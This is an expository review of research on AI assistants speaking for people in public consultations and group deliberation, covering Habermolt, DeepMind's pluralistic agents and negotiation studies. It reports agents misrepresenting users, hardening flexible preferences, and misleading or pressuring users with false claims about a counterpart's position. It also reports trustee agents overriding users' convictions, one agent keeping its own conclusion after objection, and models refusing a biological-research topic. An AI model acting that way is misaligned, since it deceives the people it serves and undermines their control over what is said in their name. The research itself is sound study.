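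Newer work supports this. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared how models answer abstract political questionnaires with how they answer 48 Swiss referendum questions, which involve concrete policies with arguments on both sides. The models leaned left on the questionnaires but clustered around the centre on the referendums, and a model's score on a Swiss voting questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums. The MIT proposals were single sentences, more like questionnaire items than referendum questions, so a trustee working from a full planning file might drift towards a different default, or drift less.

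The largest limitation is that GPT-4o generated the voters, so the delegate votes are guesses about how they would have voted. Models can caricature the groups they imitate, so real Republicans may agree with the defaults more often than 19% of the time, which would make the true shift smaller. The models also date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with current models or real people.

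In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tested the delegate half on real people. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model profiles of Americans who had reported their votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The profiles covered race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but their estimates of a whole group's vote could be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

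Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, and removing education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%, without lowering accuracy. Removing race increased the average group error. Asking each model several times did not help, and telling a model to be fair could double a group's error.

An AI delegate can therefore misrepresent people too, especially if it infers their views from who they are. But a user can spot a delegate's mistake in a draft, whereas she can't check a trustee's claim that the toll will make her better off in 2050.

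### The case for a trustee, and the problem of paternalism

People who have been misled sometimes ask for things that will harm them. Suppose a mother has read that fluoride in tap water is poisoning children, and asks her assistant to demand that the council remove it. A faithful delegate would make her case more fluently than she could, and if the council agreed, her own children might get tooth decay. A trustee would refuse, or argue for keeping the fluoride.

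Flattery gives the trustee's defenders another argument, because an assistant that only pleases its user may not do her much good. Language models tend to agree with their users, and Fulay and colleagues describe this as serving a short-term wish for approval at the expense of a long-term interest in the truth. Flattery may also do wider harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title, based on research that included a three-week study of 12 sessions.

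These are good reasons to correct factual mistakes, but the MIT trustee did much more than that. Its prompts defined a person's utility as her own benefit, in some versions listing money, relationships, happiness and career, which leaves little room for principle. A landlord may support rent control because she thinks tenants deserve security. Margaret may know that a state pension would help her and still think it wrong for the state to provide one. A trustee that votes for the pension puts her income above her convictions, even though she has made no factual mistake.

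Paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good, is easier to defend when they don't know the facts than when they know them and disagree. It is harder still to defend when it also attributes to them a view they don't hold, as if a doctor withheld a drug and then told others that the patient had refused it.

There are also political risks. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread trustee behaviour would concentrate power in the companies that provide the models, and they want any deference to an assistant's judgment to be explicit. Gudiño-Rosero warns of "political deskilling", in which citizens who trust their digital representatives may stop trying to understand what they are voting for. A government could also use a system built to represent citizens to monitor or influence them.

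A user can ask the assistant to act as a trustee. A shopkeeper might say, "Work out which parking scheme is best for my business and back that one." She has then authorised the assistant to use its judgment, much as a client authorises an investment adviser to vote her shares. But a comment also tells the council what she thinks, so the assistant should show her its choice and reasons before filing. That way, "I support option B" is true when the council reads it.

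### Arguing in private and speaking faithfully in public

Much of the conflict between the two roles disappears if the assistant treats the user and the public body differently. It can avoid flattering the user by telling her frankly when it thinks she is wrong, and still represent her faithfully by telling the public body what she has decided to say. Lawyers already work roughly this way with their clients.

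The assistant tells the mother who wants the fluoride removed that the evidence supports fluoridation and that her source is unreliable, then asks what worries her most. She might drop the letter. She might also reply that she doesn't care about the studies, because nobody should put medicine in her water without asking. That is an objection about consent, which the assistant can state as strongly as she likes without mentioning poison. If she still believes that fluoride is poisonous, the assistant can truthfully write that she fears for her children's health. It should not invent a study to support her, even though she is entitled to her opinion.

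This also fits Pitkin's account fairly well. Arguing with the user in private serves her interest, and leaving the final decision to her ensures she doesn't object to what goes out in her name. It is also close to Mansbridge's deliberative accountability, except that the assistant can have the conversation before it acts.

There is some evidence that private advice would help. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) used survey answers from 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash model each voter's views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to the voter, and asked it to recommend a party. To measure how well a party matched a voter, they multiplied the distance between the two on each issue by the issue's importance to the voter and added up the results.

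For a slim majority of voters, Gemini chose a party closer to their stated views than the one they had voted for. Its advice risked a worse match in just over 10% of cases. The gains were larger among people with little interest in politics or less formal education, who are also the least likely to use conventional voting-advice websites. However, the comparison covered only three issues, which don't capture all of anyone's politics. The voters also never saw the advice, so the study cannot show whether they would have followed it or been glad that they had.

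Gemini's advice was also biased. It recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The MIT defaults leaned left, so a developer can't correct the bias by nudging every model to the right.

Biased advice is still less harmful than a biased trustee because the user can reject it, though it is uncertain how often she would. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 participants talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, then chose how to split a £97 lottery prize they had a real chance of winning between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. However, most people already have firm views about giving money away, and someone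 who has never thought about stormwater fees may be much easier to sway.

The assistant can reduce that risk by keeping its advice out of the draft. If it disagrees with the user, it should say so in the conversation, where she can see that the opinion comes from the assistant. If it softens "I oppose" to "I have concerns about" in the letter, she may approve the draft without noticing that the assistant has weakened her position. She should also be able to end the argument. If she has heard the case for the toll and still opposes it, the assistant doesn't need to repeat it before every letter.

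Under standing delegation, the assistant can't argue privately with the user because she isn't there. If it finds a serious reason for her to reconsider, it can file as instructed anyway, follow its own judgment instead and become a trustee, or hold the submission and ask her, as a careful human agent would.

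## Habermolt: agents that deliberate while their users are away

Habermolt is a public website where AI assistants debate political, social and ethical questions for people who are away. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, two researchers in Cape Town, built it during a fellowship in 2026. *HABERMOLT*, a paper by Low and colleagues from May of that year, describes how the site works and how people used it. The idea came from the Habermas Machine, where people wrote their own opinions. On Habermolt, the assistants, which the platform calls agents, write the opinions, propose group statements and vote on them.

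There is no published evidence that any public body acts on the results, so these debates are not strictly civic submissions. But the agents speak for real users, and many work under standing delegation, where an assistant has the least opportunity to ask what its user thinks.

### From an interview to a vote

An agent first gets to know its user by chatting with her. Its instructions are to keep the conversation casual, write no more than three sentences at a time and ask one question per message. When she mentions something important about her views, the agent adds it to her profile, a block of free text that serves as its memory and that she can read and edit. She can also have an interview about a topic before the agent gives an opinion on it.

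The interview can influence the views it is supposed to record. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, July 2026) gives the example of a debate on banning social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks how much she worries about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

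The user can then switch on a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent on a schedule she chooses. The agent deals with any complaints she has made about its earlier contributions, looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges it can represent her. On Habermolt's Product Hunt launch page, Low and Duys told users that this happens "without you having to do anything".

In each debate, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences, using only the profile. It must state the user's position in the first sentence and her strongest reason in the second. It may not hedge or present both sides. If the profile gives no clear signal on the topic, the agent is supposed to write that it has no clear position.

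Agents then read all the opinions and can propose statements that the group might accept. Each agent ranks the candidates by how well they match its user's values, whether they address the question and whether they take a clear position. The platform requires agents to rank vague statements low, so an agent may vote against cautious wording that its user prefers.

Habermolt combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidate statements in pairs. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about social media for under-15s: ban it, require a parent's consent, or leave it alone and teach online safety in schools.

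| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban | Consent | Lessons |
| 3 | Consent | Lessons | Ban |
| 2 | Lessons | Ban | Consent |

The ban beats consent by 6 to 3, consent beats lessons by 7 to 2, and lessons beat the ban by 5 to 4. Every statement loses to one of the others, so the pairwise results alone do not produce a winner. The Schulze method also counts indirect victories through chains of pairwise wins, and a chain's strength is the smallest winning vote in it. The ban beats consent directly with a strength of 6, while consent can beat the ban only through lessons, with winning votes of 7 and 5 and therefore a strength of 5. The ban beats lessons through consent with a strength of 6, while lessons beat the ban directly with a strength of 5. The ban wins, although five of the nine agents ranked lessons above it.

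Suppose one of the first four agents misread its user, who would have put consent first, lessons second and the ban last. Once her ranking is corrected, the ban beats consent by only 5 to 4, and lessons beat the ban by 6 to 3. Consent's chain against the ban now has a strength of 6, while the ban's chain against consent has a strength of 5, so consent wins. In a debate this small, one agent's mistake about its user can change what the group appears to think.

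The user can edit her agent's opinion or ask the agent to rewrite it, and the platform recounts as soon as she does. A weekly email shows her the action the agent considers most likely to have misrepresented her.

Low and colleagues also tested whether the winning statements suited the participants. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten debates. Two language models then judged, from each agent's profile and opinion, whether the agent would prefer the result to a statement written in a single model call. Habermolt's winner was preferred in 62% of GPT-5.4 mini's consistent verdicts and 93% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But the winners were vague. One judge gave them an average of 2.2 and the other 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily someone could act on them, where 2 means the statement gives a general direction without saying who should do what.

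A prompt that asked for specific proposals did much better on that scale. The researchers concluded that agents did not recognise the resulting statements as their own, but only one judge model's results support this. GPT-5.4 mini chose these statements over the baseline 26% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 87% of the time. Neither model asked users anything, so both would have repeated any mistake in a user's profile.

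### Opinions that sound alike

The main evidence on fidelity comes from comparing agents' opinions with one another. The mean similarity between opinions was 0.745 when agents acted alone and 0.649 after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own opened with the same phrase.

If most users in a debate agree, faithful agents ought to sound alike, and a distinctive opinion can still misrepresent its user. The repeated phrase is harder to explain by agreement, since 36 people who share a view would rarely begin with the same words. Some of the repetition may come from the instruction to open with a clear position. If so, an agent might state its user's position correctly and lose only her wording. That would still be a disadvantage in a public consultation, where officials might mistake the comments for a form-letter campaign.

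The comparison with interviews is also weak. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who do an interview may care more about the subject, or hold more unusual views, than people who leave everything to the heartbeat. A better test would have the agent write an opinion alone, interview the same user about the same topic, write a second opinion, and ask her which one she would sign.

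Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. One possible reason is that language models use long inputs less well, though the researchers call this speculative for Habermolt. A simpler explanation is that a long profile may contain nothing about the topic. Someone may have talked to her agent for hours about schools and immigration without mentioning nuclear power. If so, an assistant that has worked with its user for months may still need to ask her about the current proposal.

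When an agent writes an opinion on something the user's profile doesn't cover, it probably falls back on the model default, as the trustees in the MIT experiment tended to. Habermolt ran its own agents on a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so their guesses would tend to err in the same direction. Low and Duys warn that if people never correct their agents, the agents will come to reflect the company that built the model.

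### Eight users out of 91

Habermolt lets users correct almost everything, but few do. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, eight (9%) had ever revised one. Yet 18% of the opinions had been revised, which suggests that either a few users made most of the corrections or agents rewrote some opinions themselves, as the heartbeat allows.

Users made only 15 complaints, about half of them after a one-off email about opinions the researchers had picked out as risky. Some users wanted their agent to tone down a claim. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others found that the agent had committed them to one position when they also saw merit in another. The researchers banned hedging to bring out what users really think, but the ban probably caused some of these mistakes. Under it, a person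 who thinks "yes, with exceptions" is recorded as thinking "yes", and representing someone faithfully includes conveying how strongly they hold a view.

One user's agent had been arguing on her behalf in expert prose she could not follow. When she objected to a passage, saying "I don't even know what this is saying", the agent removed the jargon.

Asking for a rewrite did not always work. The 15 complaints came from 12 exchanges between a user and an agent, and three of these ended without the user saving any new text. In one of the three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point about history but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. The other nine exchanges ended in a saved revision, but in two of them the user had made substantial edits by hand, including whole sentences.

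**A successful correction also leaves the agent's earlier contributions unchanged.** It usually updates the profile, which changes what the agent writes from then on. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its user supports nuclear power and has argued for it in seven debates. If she notices and corrects one, she still appears as a supporter in the other six unless she finds and edits each of them.

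The platform also cannot distinguish a user who is correcting her agent's mistake from one who has changed her mind. If the agent was wrong about nuclear power, it misrepresented her in all seven debates. If she has since changed her mind, the old opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them, and she may be content to leave them. The difference would also matter to a public agency, because a comment that never reflected its author's view ought to be removed from the file or carry a correction, while someone who has changed her mind can send a second comment explaining why.

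### Whether silence can count as approval

Turning on the heartbeat is a form of consent that, in agency-law terms, authorises the agent to join debates in which it reasonably believes it can represent the user. But the user has not agreed to any particular opinion, because none exists yet. The right to correct the agent later is supposed to make up for this, but 83 of the 91 users never used it.

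They may have been satisfied. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) provides some support for this. Its 746 participants tried agent representatives and on the whole found them useful and fair, although most would have preferred to take part themselves. But people can think a process is fair without having checked what it attributed to them.

The number of corrections depends on both how often agents are wrong and how often users check. If users correct two of 100 opinions, only two may have been wrong and users read them all, or 20 may have been wrong and users read one in ten, leaving 18 false opinions uncorrected. Habermolt's figures are not enough to tell which happened. The three abandoned exchanges also show that an opinion can go unrevised even after its user has read it and complained.

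Low and Duys attribute the silence mostly to indifference. They argue that nobody bothers to check what an agent said in a debate that will not change anything. If so, people would be more careful with a submission to a planning committee. That is plausible, but high stakes do not guarantee attention. Individual shareholders leave most of their votes uncast, even though those votes count.

A better measurement would take fairly little work. Habermolt already lets users approve an action as well as revise it, and approval from a user who has read the text is evidence that she agrees with it. The researchers could pick opinions at random, ask the users they were written for whether they agree, and estimate how often agents misrepresent people. The weekly email cannot provide that estimate because it selects the action most likely to be a mistake.

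Even if most silent users were satisfied, their silence would not count as approval of each opinion, since a user who never opened the email does not know what she would be approving. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies a similar standard to coding agents, excusing an action that the user authorised "before, or at the moment". Low and Duys themselves accept that learning what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for her.

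How much this matters depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Friends can use Habermolt privately to decide where to have dinner, and if an agent votes for the wrong restaurant, its user can change the ranking and the platform will recount. A public comment is much harder to take back, because the deadline may have passed, officials may already have relied on the text, and a neighbour or employer may have read it. So for civic submissions, letting users make corrections afterwards is useful, but it is a poor substitute for getting their approval first.

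When so few people respond, the default determines the outcome in nearly every case. On Habermolt, an opinion stands unless the user objects. An assistant could reverse this by sending the user the full text before the deadline and filing it only if she agrees. If nine in ten users ignored the message, their submissions would never go out, including many they would have been happy with. People with little spare time would probably lose the most. But losing the chance to send something they had not read is a smaller loss than having a false opinion on record. The response rate might also rise once users knew that the assistant would file nothing without their agreement.

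### The proposed remedies

Low and colleagues propose several ways to get more users to check. The platform could ask for corrections while people are already on the site, send reminders more often, and alert a user when an action has a high risk of misrepresenting her. It could also ask whether she is fixing a mistake or has changed her mind, which would take one extra click.

More reminders may not help much, since people learn to ignore frequent emails. Alerts about risky actions look more promising, but they depend on the agent detecting its own mistakes. If it is confidently wrong about a user's view of nuclear power, it probably won't alert her.

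The researchers therefore put more weight on reducing the need for correction. They would replace the single block of memory with separate entries that a user could inspect and edit, each linked to the contributions it had influenced. The woman whose agent misreported her views on nuclear power could then delete one entry and see all seven debates it had influenced. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* similarly argues that when governments use AI to summarise what the public tells them, officials should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it.

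Linked entries would raise another question of consent, because the agent could rewrite all seven opinions at once without the user seeing the new texts. It would be safer for the agent to list the affected opinions, suggest a change to each, and let her decide. In a public consultation, the assistant may be unable to change the originals anyway, but she could use the list to see which agencies to write to.

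Low and colleagues suggest that an agent might also improve its interviews by using its existing memory to find gaps and contradictions, then asking about them. If a user has told it that she wants both lower taxes and more spending on buses, it could ask which she would give up. Answering takes her a minute or two before the debate, when her answer can still shape what the agent writes.

By July, Low and Duys had come to think that revision, which they had designed almost as an afterthought, deserved more attention than any other part of the platform. They wrote that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. They want agents that can distinguish a real basis for speaking from a guess. Habermolt's agents already had instructions to join only debates they could handle and to admit when they had no clear position, but these alone were evidently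 not enough.

The July account mentions no new version of the platform and no trial of these remedies, and no new version seems to have appeared since. Low and Duys have released the code, so other researchers could run the trials. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology, lists the site as "Likely Active".

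## Google DeepMind's pluralistic agents: how hard should an assistant argue?

Low and Duys told Habermolt's agents to take a clear side, but they did not measure whether a more forceful agent got more for its user. Prabhu, Jacy Reese Anthis and six colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in experiments published in November 2026. Each of their "pluralistic agents" interviews one person and then speaks for that person in a group that writes a policy.

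The researchers first had groups of agents representing simulated people write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed so easily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest round the design allowed. In 90% of cases, a simulated person found the rule she most wanted in her own group's policy, but in 69% of cases she also found it in the policy of a group she had no part in. Influence is hard to measure when nearly everyone gets what they want, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

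### Influence over a shared budget

Each budget discussion involved agents for five simulated Americans, whom the researchers picked from a bank of 368. The agents interviewed the people they represented about a topic such as AI and privacy, then took turns messaging the group. After each round, a separate model called the Policy Writer divided the budget among four priorities. For privacy, these were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and letting people own and earn money from their data.

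To measure influence, the researchers compared the budget a person wanted before the discussion with the one the group ended up with. If $p_i$ is the percentage she wanted for priority $i$ and $g_i$ is the group's, the score is

$$100-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lvert p_i-g_i\rvert$$

Suppose she wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the score is 80. The formula halves the sum because every point one priority loses goes to another and would otherwise count twice.

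A score of 80 doesn't show that her agent achieved anything, since an even split would be just as close to her wishes if she hadn't taken part. The researchers therefore also compared each person's wishes with the budgets of groups that did not include her. In a repeat of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, the budget of a person's own group scored 74.99 on average, while those of other groups on the same topic scored 68.77. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised the score by about 6.2 points on average.

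The main experiment covered 5,947 discussions, after the researchers dropped 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied what each simulated person told her agent to do. Agents had more influence when they wrote more, cooperated less or stated the person's preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later in the round also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with no significant differences among the other three models.

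| Change | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative setting instead of most | about 3.1 points |
| Stating the person's exact percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 points |
| Asking for more than the person wants instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 points |

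The first two rows apply the reported average effect across the whole range of settings. These differences are large compared with the 6.2 points that having an agent added on average. Writing at length instead of tersely added more than half as much as having an agent at all.

It made no significant difference whether agents argued in careful logical steps or made simple appeals to emotion. Good reasons may still matter, because the instruction changed the style of the argument, and a weak argument can also be written in numbered steps. But it is worrying that length made a difference when the style of reasoning didn't.

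Exaggerating did not give agents more influence. The researchers told some agents to wait for the first draft and then overstate their case. If a person wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent was to say she needed 100%. These agents had less influence than agents that gave the true figures in the main experiment, and about the same influence in the Gemini repeat. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of the honest agents, because the exaggerating agents had to wait for a draft.

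All of these results depend on the Policy Writer, which was always Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its instructions were to write a policy that reflected what the representatives said, so an agent that wrote 100 words gave it more to reflect than one that wrote five. The researchers also told it to make real changes after each round, which may have helped whichever agent spoke last. A different drafter, or instructions to give each person equal weight, might remove much of the effect. The finding would also matter for written consultations if officials used a model to condense the comments, since long comments might sway that model too.

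### What 746 people thought of being represented

The second part of the study involved real people. Prabhu and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and 746 passed an attention check. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different AI policy topic each time:

- She argued for herself in a group with four AI agents playing other people.
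- An agent asked her three questions and then spoke for her in a group of agents.
- A single AI interviewed her, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, based on a questionnaire after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for the final ratings out of 10 and 40% for ratings during the process, so 68% is the most favourable of the three figures. Participants rated representation and direct participation about equally fair. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so direct participation may still have a small advantage.

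People generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but how accurate they thought the agent was explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". A more faithful agent would not have solved this, because the participant wanted to take part directly. Another participant, however, found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when speaking directly.

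People's own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them, a small but statistically significant difference. Some of the change in both cases may come from answering the same question twice. Still, these changes point to a weakness in the influence score, which compares the result with what a person wanted beforehand. If someone would have changed their mind during the discussion, an agent that holds out for their original budget gets a better score but represents them less well.

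The opposite complaint was that agents gave in too easily. "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," one participant wrote. The researchers had randomly made some agents less cooperative, and people with those agents more strongly preferred being represented to speaking themselves. They also rated the single AI higher relative to speaking themselves, although their agent had no part in either process, so the result may reflect how they felt about the direct discussion as much as how they felt about their agent. If users do like pushy agents, though, developers have a commercial reason to supply them, which leaves the other people in the discussion worse off.

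Nobody in the study deliberated with other humans. When asked to imagine doing so, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring to be represented by an agent. The budgets also had no effect on anyone, so participants had nothing at stake when their agents argued about funding for deepfake detection. A participant would probably be less forgiving if her agent lost an argument about a bypass behind her house.

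### Whether loyalty requires pressing every advantage

An assistant that took an agent's duty of loyalty to mean winning as much of the budget as possible would write at length, refuse to compromise and try to speak last. But some of these tactics would misrepresent its user. If she gave three short answers in an interview, the assistant can hardly fill several 100-word messages without adding reasons of its own. Refusing to compromise would also give the group a false account of her position if she would happily meet the others halfway.

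*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of distortion in 11,200 simulated negotiations, such as the sale of a used car. It compared agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that had only a written description of what the user wanted. Agents with a user present got 13.7% more on average. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of negotiations, versus 2.92% for agents without one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

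This hardening was almost unrelated to how well the agent did. The extra gains depended on what the user told the agent. They disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you", and about half remained when she gave real answers only at the start. To get a better result for its user, an assistant should therefore ask her more questions before it starts to argue.

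Consulting the user has its own risk, since the agent may misreport the state of the talks to her. This happened in about 13% of the negotiations with a user present. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or improperly pressured its user in 50% of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. An assistant that asks its user whether to concede a point should therefore show her the other side's actual words. The users in this experiment were language models, and real people might be better or worse at noticing when they are being misled.

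Lawyers have to balance loyalty and restraint too. In the Minnesota Court Rules, the official comment to *Rule 1.3 Diligence* says a lawyer should show zeal for the client but is "not bound" to press for every advantage or to use offensive tactics. Under *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, lawyers in court may argue one side as persuasively as they can, but they may not knowingly make false statements, and they must disclose directly adverse legal authority that the opponent has missed. *Rule 3.9 Advocate in Nonadjudicative Proceedings* extends these duties to official hearings of legislatures and rulemaking agencies, where lawyers must also disclose that they represent someone. When no opponent is present in court, a lawyer must also reveal the material facts on both sides, but Rule 3.9 does not extend that duty to these hearings, so lawyers there need not present the other side's case.

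Lawyers' rules do not bind an assistant, but they suggest a sensible standard. An assistant may argue only its user's side, but it may not deceive the group. The DeepMind agents' basic instructions partly met this standard. The agents had to attribute views to the person they represented and never credit her with a view she had not expressed. They could say what they thought she would want if they presented it as a guess, but they could not accept or reject a proposal for her. The researchers' instruction to exaggerate conflicted with these rules, and they left it out of the study with real people.

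Within those limits, an assistant should argue as strongly as its user feels. If she would give up her summer to stop a road, it shouldn't drop her objection when the group offers a cycle path, but if she only mildly prefers another route, it should say so and then listen. Asking her in the interview what she would and would not trade away could establish how strongly she feels.

One objection to matching the user so closely is that people of lower status tend to speak less in groups, so an agent that copied a shy user's manner would carry her disadvantage into the discussion. The agent can avoid this by matching how strongly she feels rather than how confidently she speaks. A tenant who cares deeply about damp in her flat may mumble about it at a meeting, but her assistant can state the complaint plainly without making it stronger than she means it.

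### When better agents buy influence

If influence depends on how people instruct their agents, people who know what to ask for will have more of it. Telling an agent to write longer messages takes almost no effort, but a first-time user may not know that it helps. In the survey, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate the process through their agents.

Better models can also give their users an advantage, and they usually cost more. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, the stronger model, Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more than Haiku 4.5 as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were worse off. *The Automated but Risky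 Game* (2025) likewise found that users lost money when their weaker agents bargained against stronger ones.

A stronger model does not always get more for its own side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 as a buyer made more balanced deals, leaving more of the gains to the seller. Aggressive instructions do not reliably help either. They had no significant effect in Anthropic's market, and across 480 debates, *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) found no consistent advantage from telling a model to manipulate its opponent. The DeepMind result may differ partly because a buyer can walk away from a stubborn seller, whereas the members of a budget group are stuck with one another and with a drafter who tries to accommodate everyone.

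Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) add in *Agentic Inequality* that people will differ in how many agents they can run. A well-funded group could overwhelm a public consultation with large numbers of them. But cheap, capable agents could also narrow gaps in expertise. Which effect is larger will depend partly on price and partly on each forum's rules.

An assistant can't solve this problem by holding back on its own. If it writes 20 words out of courtesy while four other agents write 100 each, its user loses influence. If all five write 100, their advantages roughly cancel out and everyone has more to read. The forum therefore has to set the limit. Prabhu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, speaking budgets that would let each agent speak up to, say, ten times, whenever it chose. A word limit and a random speaking order would deal with two of the effects they found. The forum could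 also ask every user for exact percentages, so that nobody gains by being the only one to give them.

A simple average of those percentages would be unaffected by length and manner, but it would reward exaggeration. Suppose four people want 20% for a priority and a fifth wants 40%. The average is 24%. If the fifth asks for 100% instead, the average rises to 36%, much closer to the 40% she wants. The median, the middle of the five figures, stays at 20% either way. But medians for four priorities may not add up to 100%, and neither method uses people's reasons, which are the point of deliberating.

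*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals for handling unequal models. One is a baseline service for everyone, and the other is credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Such credentials might suit a marketplace but not a planning consultation, where residents with basic agents need to be in the same discussion as the developer with an expensive one. A public body could instead provide the same model to everyone who takes part, but it would need safeguards against steering what residents say about its own plans. If it also limited each person to one agent, it would have to check who is behind each agent, which would bring back the conflict with anonymous comment that Oakland Privacy raised over SB 1159.

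## Training an assistant to represent a person, and measuring whether it does

If a resident's agent gets her view wrong, giving every resident the same model doesn't help her. Developers can train a model to speak for a particular person, but they first have to decide what counts as doing that well. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a formal standard in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* and trained models to see how closely the models could meet it.

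### Judging a representative by the outcome

Jarrett and colleagues think a model can represent a person without writing the same words with the same probabilities in every situation, because much of what people write has no bearing on what the group decides. For example, a representative doesn't need to reproduce someone's spelling mistakes. Checking one reply at a time can miss problems, since a model that nearly matches the person may make small errors that build up over several rounds.

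They compare outcomes instead. A representative is faithful if the group reaches a decision that is worth as much to its members, on average, as the one they would have reached with the person present. The measure of failure is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here π* is how the real people behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves once a model replaces one or more of them. The procedure τ turns the group's contributions into an outcome ω, and Q gives the value of that outcome to each member. 𝓛 measures the difference between the average values under π* and π̃. The formula takes the largest difference across all the procedures and valuations under consideration, so a perfect score is zero.

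The experiment used data from the development of the Habermas Machine, covering 1,662 small-group discussions and 2,290 people in Britain. The models replaced people only at the step where participants criticise a draft group statement. Participants had already written their opinions, so the models did not have to work out anyone's position from nothing.

Jarrett and colleagues trained two existing language models further (fine-tuning), one with 1 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Each training example contained the question, the participant's opinion, the draft, and what the same person had written in other debates. Training made the models more likely to produce the critique the person actually wrote. In trials with the smaller model, past writing was a much better guide than a demographic profile, and adding the profile to the writing hardly helped.

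The researchers fine-tuned the models on data from 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others, who had discussed different questions. They used the same 462 people to decide when to stop training, which may slightly inflate the results. For comparison, they ran the same models without fine-tuning and treated the participants' real critiques as the upper limit on performance.

Fine-tuning made the models better at standing in for participants. Critiques from the untrained models led to group statements that participants would have liked significantly less, while critiques from the fine-tuned models reduced approval little or not at all. Another model estimated how much each participant would have agreed, and no participant judged the statements directly. PaLM 2, a much larger model, also compared the group statements with those that the real critiques had produced. When the small untrained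 model replaced everyone in the group, the resulting statements fell 30% short of the ceiling, and when it replaced only one person, they fell 13% short.

The 13% figure gives limited reassurance because of a weakness in the definition. If the procedure ignores unusual views, a model can misstate one without changing the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small gap to the software that wrote the group statements, which tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest.

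One participant in a debate on a wealth tax accepted the tax but warned that the rich would leave if it was too severe. Writing on this person's behalf, the small fine-tuned model left out the warning and agreed with the draft, saying it "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger model kept the warning. If the group statement would have omitted the warning in either case, both models were equally faithful by the outcome standard.

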